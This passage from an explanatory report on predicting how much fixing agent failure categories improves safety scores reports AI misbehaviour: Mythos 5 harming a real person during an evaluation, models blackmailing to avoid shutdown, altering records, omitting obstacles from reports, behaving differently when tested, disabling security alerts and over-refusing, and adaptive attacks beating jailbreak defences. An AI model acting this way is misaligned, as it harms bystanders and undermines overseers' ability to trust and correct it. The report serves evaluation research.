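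Luan and colleagues also repeated each of 54 successful runs three times with the same settings. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 runs failed at least once, even though the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, was set to zero. At most 64 of the original 600 runs had succeeded, so many of those successes were probably lucky. Without a placebo for comparison, a harmless fix tested on these 54 runs would have appeared to break about half of them.

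A rerun can also pass even if the fault remains. In one task, the system had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. It never found the weather records, but on a rerun it guessed 30% from general knowledge, and the grader accepted the answer. The office agent could also pass a replay by guessing the right John, so someone should check a sample of successful replays for the original fault.

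The more tries a repair method gets, the more likely it is to succeed by luck. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces one step at a time, trying up to three corrections for each, and counts a step as responsible if any of them turns the failure into a success. The paper reports repairing 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%). In a ten-step run, this procedure allows up to 30 tries. If each had a 5% chance of succeeding for reasons unrelated to whether the step was at fault, 79% of failures would appear repaired. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing a correction first, then testing it on fresh continuations against a placebo with the same number of tries.

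Most of the 555 repairs were also never tested with a real replay. For 354 of them, spread across three of the four benchmarks, a model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed. The researchers ran the corrected code only on the programming benchmark, where it repaired 201 of 488 failures (41.2%).

On that benchmark, a rival method that lets the model criticise and rewrite its whole answer repaired 80.3% of failures, but with larger edits. A developer who only wants working programs would prefer this method, but it is less useful for estimating the gain from fixing one category of failure, because a rewrite may fix several faults at once.

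Preparing an agent for replay can change its behaviour too. CausalFlow requires the agent to write its work as separate, labelled steps, and on school maths problems this format lowered accuracy from 88.1% to 75.0%. The repairs brought accuracy back to 88.1%, which only made up for the loss caused by the format. An evaluator should check that the version of the agent set up for replay scores the same as the version people will use.

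### Restoring the right state

A replay is informative only if the restored run matches the original in everything that affects what happens next. DoVer saves the system's state at each step and reloads it. ReplayRCA resets its simulated shop, repeats every recorded action, and checks that each response is identical to the original. SymTrace restarts the agents and answers their requests with recorded replies, stopping if a request differs from the record.

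SymTrace reproduced the original failure in 80.8% of replays, compared with 68.0% for complete reruns. The advantage was about 26 points when at least nine steps came before the failure, but most failures happened earlier than that. External conditions can still change the outcome after the restored steps. In one case, a request to Wikipedia succeeded in the original run but failed in the replay because of a rate limit.

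Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, examined how closely restored runs match the originals. They took 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps for messaging, music, payments and so on, and reran the recorded code without calling a model. Under strict checks of the printed output, the databases and the final verdict, 42 matched. When they also reset the random-number generator before every interaction, 68 matched.

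Much of that 26-run gap arose because the printed expiry times of login tokens differed. When Liu and Lu compared only the databases and verdicts, the gap shrank to four runs. Ignoring the printed text is reasonable when replaying fixed code, but a live agent reads that text and might react to it.

Passing all the checks doesn't guarantee that two restored runs will continue alike. Liu and Lu restored one run in two ways, and the copies matched on output, databases and verdict. When they made the same password-reset request in both, the visible responses were identical, but the databases stored different reset codes because the random-number generators were at different points. In another test on the same pair, logging out of one session blocked a second session in one copy, while in the other copy the second session could still add a playlist.

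Liu and Lu didn't measure whether such differences change the estimated effect of a fix. A placebo should cancel some of the error, because both continuations start from the same restored state. But it can't correct for a restored state that no longer produces the failure, because both continuations would then succeed and a good fix would appear to have no effect.

### From replayed runs to a category gain

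To estimate a category gain, the developer needs a rule that can be applied without knowing how a run will end. For category A (acting without necessary information), the rule could be to ask the user before acting if a name matches more than one person in the address book. A correction chosen with hindsight, such as "write a better email at step 43", can't be applied to runs that nobody has examined.

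Suppose the developer replays the 110 unsafe runs that contain A, and 60% become safe with this rule, compared with 20% with the placebo. The net effect is 40% of 110, or 44 runs, which would add 4.4 points to the safety score.

Safe runs need replaying as well, because a fix can break them. The agent may have guessed the right John, for example, while a user who has to answer the question misremembers and names the wrong one. Suppose that 38 of the 800 safe runs become unsafe with the rule, and 30 become unsafe with the placebo. The rule is then responsible for a net 8 new failures:

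| Runs replayed | Number | Safe with the rule | Safe with the placebo | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, A only | 50 | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| Unsafe, A with B or C | 60 | 26 | 12 | +14 |
| Safe | 800 | 762 | 770 | −8 |
| Total | 910 | 828 | 792 | +36 |

The estimated gain is therefore 3.6 points instead of 4.4. As a formula:

gain = [110 × (0.60 − 0.20) − 800 × (0.0475 − 0.0375)] / 1,000 = 0.036

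This is below the range of 5 to 11 points for an ideal fix. The rule can fall short of that range because it doesn't always remove A and has side effects. In the table, the rule rescues a net 60% of the runs with A alone but only 23% of those with a second fault. This suggests that the second fault is often enough to make a run unsafe, which the labels could not show.

Leaving out the safe runs can also make a fix look worse than it is. In some of the 800 safe runs, the agent avoided A by luck and might commit it on another attempt. If 20 of the 800 became unsafe with the rule and 30 with the placebo, the rule would prevent a net 10 failures among the safe runs, and the gain would be 5.4 points.

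The calculation assumes that the rule has no effect on the 90 unsafe runs without A. That is reasonable if the rule is a software check that acts only when a name is ambiguous. With such a check, the developer also doesn't need to replay safe runs in which it would never act. An instruction in the prompt could affect any run, so the developer would have to replay all 1,000 from the beginning.

With one continuation per run for the rule and one for the placebo, chance alone could move the estimate of 3.6 by about 2 points in either direction. Using five of each reduces the margin to about 0.9 points but requires 9,100 continuations. More than half of the uncertainty comes from the safe runs, because there are so many of them. These margins cover only the randomness of the continuations, and using a different set of test cases would add more uncertainty.

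### Testing a suspected cause after a real incident

Replay can also show that a plausible cause of a serious failure made no difference. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took harmful actions against a real person during a cybersecurity evaluation with internet access. The person had nothing to do with the test, which was run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The model had called the people it was targeting "personas", which suggested that it had mistaken them for simulated characters. If it had only lacked information, as in category A, supplying that information should have prevented the harmful actions.

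Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by restoring the run to a point just before a harmful step. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary, which the model then works from. The researchers edited this summary. In every version, they replaced wording that described real people as simulated with neutral wording. They also added between 0 and 16 clarifications indicating that the person was real and unrelated to the test, and that the internet connection was live. They tested nine different numbers of clarifications, with 25 continuations for each. A language model simulated all the tools' responses, so the tested model could not reach the real internet.

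Mythos 5 still went ahead in all 25 continuations, even with all 16 clarifications added. With a sample this small, the true share in which it would stop could be as high as about 11%, but a lack of information clearly wasn't the main reason it went ahead.

The researchers also questioned the model separately, using the same summaries. With about four clarifications, it usually answered that going ahead would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. It could therefore use the information to answer a question but didn't act on it during the task.

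This result would mean little if editing the summary could never change the model's behaviour, so the researchers tested whether it could by adding an explicit prohibition to the 16 clarifications. Mythos 5 then went ahead in only 3 of 25 continuations, which shows that the method could detect an effect.

Other models behaved differently in the same situation, and Opus 5.5 never went ahead. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that this may be partly because the model more often suspected a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). They left GPT-6 Astra out of the main analysis because it too often recognised that the environment was simulated. Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the record. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the harmful actions in 83% of these replays, compared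 with 0% to 13% for three other models.

The replays start at a point where the model was already close to causing harm, so these percentages don't measure the failure rate in the original evaluation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives that rate as nine of 43 runs, counting all actions beyond the permitted scope. To estimate how much the prohibition would improve the safety score, someone would have to replay the other eight unsafe runs and the 34 remaining runs, each with a placebo.

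## Why real fixes gain less or more than estimated

The most reliable way to test an estimate is to make the change and measure the score again. The three studies below sorted agents' failures into categories and then changed the agents. None published a predicted gain beforehand, but their failure counts allow a rough comparison between the gain from an ideal fix and the actual gain.

### Three attempts at a fix

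Zhang and colleagues tried to fix the ten failure modes in AGENT-SAFETYBENCH by listing them in the agent's instructions. They wrote a short prompt that names the modes and tells the agent to avoid them, and a long one that adds fuller descriptions and examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.4% on safety without either prompt and stayed below 70% even with the long one. If the ten modes cover every unsafe run, fixing all of them completely would have gained 40.6 points. The actual gain was less than 10.6 points, or about a quarter of that. GPT-4o also improved a little, while a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, did not improve.

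Those were 2024 models, but Naik and colleagues tried a similar prompt on newer ones. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 0.4 points, Gemini 3 Pro gained 0.3 and GPT-5.2 Pro lost 0.3. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the weaker models in their test, gained 5.5. Such a prompt may help most when an agent can follow the advice but doesn't already do so, which would explain why the weakest models in the first study and the strongest in the second gained almost nothing.

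Their automatic checks on tool calls did better, raising Claude Opus 4.5's pass rate by 4.8 points. The checks targeted fault types that made up about 84% of the model's classified failures. Because the model was 26 points short of a perfect pass rate, a developer going by that 84% share would have expected a gain of about 22 points, so the checks look like a poor fix.

Part of the shortfall comes from the estimate, though. A scenario counts as passed only if both the tool calls and the final answer are right, but the fault types describe only tool calls. Claude Opus 4.5 made the right calls in 81.8% of scenarios, gave the right answer in 82.8%, and did both in 73.7%. So about 9% of scenarios failed on the calls alone, 8% on the answer alone, and 9% on both. If the 84% refers to failures with wrong calls, an ideal fix for the three types would have gained about 15 points if the wrong calls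 caused the wrong answers, and about 8 if they didn't. The real gain was between a third and two thirds of the ideal gain.

The opposite happened in the third case. ChatDev is a simulated software company in which agents play roles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer. Cemri and colleagues noticed that the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion with the chief executive before they had dealt with all the requirements. They rewrote the agents' roles so that only the senior agent could end a conversation. The success rate on 32 programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4%, a gain of 9.4 points.

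Disobeying an assigned role accounts for only 1.5% of the labels in MAST. Even if ChatDev's failed runs had three labels each, 4.5% of them would have this fault, and an ideal fix would gain about 3 points. The share may be higher in ChatDev than in the pooled data, but the same change also told the reviewing agents to look for unusual cases specific to each task. Incorrect or incomplete checking makes up 17.3% of the labels, so this instruction could easily have contributed more than the one about roles.

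The gain could also be luck, because 9.4 points is three tasks out of 32. Even if the new prompts turned three failures into passes and no passes into failures, a useless change that altered three results would move them all in the same direction a quarter of the time. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, the same prompts gained only 0.7 points, though ChatDev already solved 89.6% of those problems, which left less room for improvement.

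In a bigger change, the work went back for revision until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that every review had been addressed. This raised success on the 32 tasks to 40.6%. Cemri and colleagues don't consider either gain substantial, since most of the tasks still failed.

### Faults that survive the fix

A real fix seldom removes a fault from every run. Järviniemi and colleagues added a clear, explicit prohibition to the Mythos 5 replays, and the model still took the prohibited action in 3 of 25 continuations.

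Incomplete removal costs more when runs have several faults. Suppose a new prompt removes each occurrence of the office agent's faults (A, acting without necessary information; B, trusting a tool's output unchecked; C, breaking a stated constraint) with probability *q*, independently of the others. If any one fault is enough to make a run unsafe, a run with *k* faults becomes safe only if all *k* disappear, which has probability *q*^*k*. With *q* = 0.5:

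| Faults in the run | Unsafe runs | Chance of becoming safe | Runs saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 120 | 50% | 60 |
| Two | 70 | 25% | 17.5 |
| Three | 10 | 12.5% | 1.25 |
| Total | 200 | | 78.75 |

Because any remaining fault can still make a run fail, a prompt that halves how often each fault occurs prevents only 39% of the failures and gains 7.9 points instead of 10. This may be one reason why prompts against ten failure modes at once achieve so little. If each failure had needed all of its faults, removing any one of them would have made the run safe. A run with *k* faults would then become safe with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*, where *q* is the chance of removing each fault, and the same prompt would gain 12.1 points.

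How much of a fault survives also depends on the model. Cemri and colleagues tried two changes to AG2, a system in which agents solve school maths problems together. One was a clearer prompt with a section on verifying the answer. The other split the work between a solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the conversation. They ran 200 problems six times with each version:

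| Version of AG2 | Accuracy with GPT-4 | Accuracy with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Clearer prompt | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| Three roles | 85.50% | 88.83% |

The three roles raised the score by 4.6 points with GPT-4o but by only 0.75 with GPT-4, although the two models started within half a point of each other. The GPT-4 gain was not statistically significant. A developer who used the gain on one model to estimate the gain on the other would have been far off.

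### New faults and needless refusals

Some fixes remove one fault and introduce another. For example, an agent can apply an instruction more widely than its writer meant. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a case in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications. That instruction was an ordinary request, not a safety fix, but an agent could also apply a rule such as "never contact anyone without permission" too widely.

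Changing the whole system can also move failures from one category to another. With the same model and similar programming tasks, Cemri and colleagues found that MetaGPT, another simulated software company, had 60% to 68% fewer design and coordination failures than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many failures in checking the work. They think MetaGPT had more checking failures because its design puts less emphasis on testing and review, which have separate phases in ChatDev. These failures would offset part of the gain for a team that switched from ChatDev to MetaGPT to reduce design and coordination failures.

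New versions of a model can get worse in categories that nobody was working on. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes an OpenAI system card reporting that the two models performed much like their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI also found that the models had become easier to jailbreak (trick into answering forbidden requests), and had to adjust which high-risk requests they refuse. The quoted passages don't identify the training changes responsible, but the results are a reason for developers to measure every category again after a fix, including the ones that the fix wasn't meant to affect.

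More refusal is a different kind of side effect because it raises the safety score. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi and colleagues found that training on a few hundred safety examples made small models much safer, but that too many examples made them refuse harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones. If the office agent learned to refuse to email anyone with a common first name, category A would shrink and the safety score would rise by the full predicted amount.

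Zhang and colleagues have a good way to detect whether a fix gains points by making an agent refuse legitimate work. They marked each test case according to whether an agent could complete it safely, and measured helpfulness separately from safety. The safest agents were about as helpful as the least safe ones on cases that could be completed safely, and much less helpful on the others, as they should be. If a fix lowers helpfulness on the cases that can be completed safely, at least some of its gain came from refusing legitimate work.

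### Attackers who change their method

If a failure depends on an attacker, the attacker can respond to the fix. Suppose a security test hides malicious instructions in emails half the time and in web pages the other half. The email attacks succeed 40% of the time and the web page attacks 30%, so the overall failure rate is 35%. A perfect defence against malicious emails lowers it to 15%, a gain of 20 points. But a real attacker who knew the success rates would have used email before the fix and would use web pages after it, so that attacker's success rate falls only from 40% to 30%.

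In practice the loss can be much greater, because attackers also look for ways around the defence itself. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original figures were correct for the attacks used at the time, but those attacks had not been changed in response to the defences.

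An evaluator can allow for this by letting the attacker try again after every fix. OpenAI does something similar in its audits, where agents with a large computing budget modify a task, observe how the model responds, and adjust the next attempt. The gain from a security fix should be measured as the fall in the success rate of attackers who have had time to study the fix.

### One change that repairs several categories

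A fix can also gain more than the estimate for its category, usually because it affects other categories as well. Suppose the office agent's developer trains it to check facts before acting, hoping to eliminate A. The training removes A from 80% of the runs that contain it and, as a side effect, B from 50%. If any one fault is enough to make a run unsafe, it saves:

- 40 of the 50 runs with A alone
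- 20 of the 40 runs with B alone
- 16 of the 40 runs with both (80% × 50%).

That is 76 runs, or 7.6 points, compared with 4 points if the training had affected only A. The developer's guaranteed gain from an ideal fix for A was 5 points, so an imperfect fix would have gained 2.6 points more than that.

In the MAST case studies, fixes seem to have also reduced failures they weren't aimed at. When Cemri and colleagues labelled the failures again after each change, they found fewer faults across the different modes. The same judge labelled both versions, but its error rates may differ between them, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

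Fewer faults didn't always mean a better score. Cemri and colleagues concluded from the fault labels that reorganising the agents worked better than rewriting the prompts for both systems. But AG2's accuracy with GPT-4 was much higher with the clearer prompt than with the reorganised agents, and with GPT-4o the two fixes did equally well. Some of the faults that the reorganisation removed had probably been doing little harm.

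### Whether the gain carries over

A fix can achieve its whole predicted gain on the test and very little elsewhere. The best evidence comes from work on Anthropic's Claude 4 models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses these models' tendency to sometimes take seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers used three tests in which the model can pursue its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions in 22% of cases on average.

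They first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses that avoided the harmful option. This helped surprisingly little. Responses that also discussed the ethics of the situation worked much better. To get them, the researchers added instructions about values while generating the responses and deleted those instructions before training. Finally, they tried conversations in which a person faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

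| Training data | Tokens | Harmful choices on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, harmful option avoided | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, but more of it | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two look equally good on these tests, but the model trained on advice did best on a separate automated audit covering many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on audits the researchers had kept separate from training.

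Anthropic's released models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had some training on dilemmas similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never committed blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are stronger evidence.

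The advice data worked well only after a model rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that last step in preparing the data, the rate of harmful choices was 19% instead of about 1%. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems also cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why these methods work, and most of their experiments used small and medium-sized models.

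Training on a test's own cases makes its score unreliable for estimating gains, because the score no longer shows how often the model would misbehave in a new situation. Kutasov and colleagues think such training is reasonable for a narrow fault, such as one particular jailbreak, but not when the test stands for something broader. Blackmail was a broader fault. After the blackmail rate had fallen, Anthropic explored other simulated workplaces and found agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human proxy.

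Most safety benchmarks could not have revealed those failures. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks defined in advance. They also warn that a better score doesn't necessarily mean proportionally less harm. For example, halving a model's toxicity score may not halve the harm it does.

### Models that recognise the test

A score can also improve because the model has become better at recognising tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

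A model may consider that it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic tried to measure the effect on behavior more directly by examining models' internal activity during its audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema criticizes Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can subtract the effect from a measured gain.

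It is also unclear why newer Claude models did better in replays of Mythos 5's attack on a real developer. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models recognising the test.

A study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen at OpenAI found that models behave worse when they think someone is testing them. The study used a test of whether coding agents respect warnings and compared six models' results with similar situations in anonymised records of real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

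Which test the models thought they were taking mattered more. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection, presumably because they treated the warning as an attack.

Suppose a developer rewrites the warnings to look more official, and 20% of attempts switch from the second guess to the first. If the guess causes the difference, the score rises by 0.20 × 38.5 = 7.7 points. In real use, where the models seldom think about tests, the gain could be close to zero. The same figures suggest that a fix for one category could worsen results in another, since an agent trained harder to resist prompt injection might start ignoring legitimate warnings.

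The test was still useful for comparing models, because those that scored higher also tended to respect warnings more often in real use. The comparison covered only six models, and the test cases only roughly matched real ones. But on this evidence, developers can be more confident that a higher score means a better model than that a ten-point gain on the test means a ten-point gain in use.

OpenAI also has its models continue real, de-identified conversations while another model simulates the tools' responses. This removes many of the clues in an invented scenario, though a capable model can still detect inconsistencies in the simulated responses.

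### What road crashes show about critical reasons

Road safety researchers have dealt for much longer with the difference between a cause's share of failures and the gain from fixing it. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigated 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007 and assigned each a "critical reason", usually the last failure in the chain of events leading to the crash. In the agency's summary, Singh (2015) assigned the critical reason to the driver in an estimated 94% of crashes, and to vehicles and to road or weather conditions in about 2% each.

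The critical reason is a primary label, chosen by a rule that favours the last event before the crash. If a driver brakes too late on a badly lit bend, the rule assigns the crash to the driver, although better lighting might also have prevented it. Singh cautioned against reading the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a judgement of fault. Many people still quoted the figure as if removing human drivers would prevent 94% of crashes.

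In 2020, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety used more than 5,000 crashes from the same survey to estimate how many crashes automated cars would prevent. If the cars only perceived the road better than people do and removed the risk of a drunk, drowsy or ill driver, they would prevent about a third of the crashes, 24% due to errors of perception and 10% due to incapacitated drivers. The rest involved faults such as driving too fast for the conditions or misjudging what another driver would do. Automated cars could have those faults too, unless their designers put safety ahead of the passenger's wish to arrive sooner.

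An industry group, Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, objected that automated cars would also obey speed limits and other traffic laws, in which case the institute's own figures implied 72%. The two estimates differ because they assume different fixes for the same crashes.

Results from real driverless cars have since been better than the one-third estimate. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for the driverless taxi company Waymo, compared its cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles and found that the cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The comparison covers only the cities where Waymo operates, and serious injuries occur in a small share of crashes, so it doesn't directly test either estimate. But it suggests that the institute's narrower assumption was too pessimistic for at least one real system.

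### Comparing the prediction with the result

Any developer can check an estimate in the same way:

1. Before making the fix, write down the predicted gain and how it was calculated.
2. Collect fresh test cases of the same kind, which nobody used to choose the categories or design the fix.
3. Run both the old and the new version on them, with the same rule for judging safety.
4. Have people check a sample of the verdicts and labels for each version.
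5. Divide the measured gain by the predicted gain.

The old version also needs to be run on the fresh cases, because they may be easier or harder than the first set. Another reason is regression to the mean. A category that looked largest partly by chance will tend to be smaller on new cases, even without a fix.

Suppose the office agent's developer adds a rule that the agent must ask the user whenever a name is ambiguous, and the safety score on fresh cases rises by 3.6 points, from 80% to 83.6%. That gain is 0.33 times the 11-point maximum based on category A's share, 0.72 times the 5 points guaranteed by an ideal fix, and equal to the 3.6 points estimated by replaying recorded runs. The developer should record every estimate in advance, because it would be easy to pick the most flattering one afterwards.

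The ratio also needs a margin of error. With 1,000 independent fresh runs of each version, the 95% interval around a gain of 3.6 points is about 0.2 to 7.0, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.02 to 0.64. With 5,000 runs of each, the ratio's interval narrows to 0.19 to 0.46. Using the same cases for both versions usually helps, because some of the variation between cases cancels out.

To find out why a ratio is low, the developer can label the remaining failures. Suppose the new version has 164 unsafe runs in 1,000, compared with 200 for the old one, and the number containing A has fallen from 110 to 30. The rule has removed most of A, but the total has fallen by only 36 because the number of unsafe runs without A has risen from 90 to 134. The developer can look for the cause in those 44 extra runs. If most of them contained both A and B under the old version, B was enough to make them unsafe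 without A, and it is the next thing to fix. If most were safe before, the rule is causing new failures.
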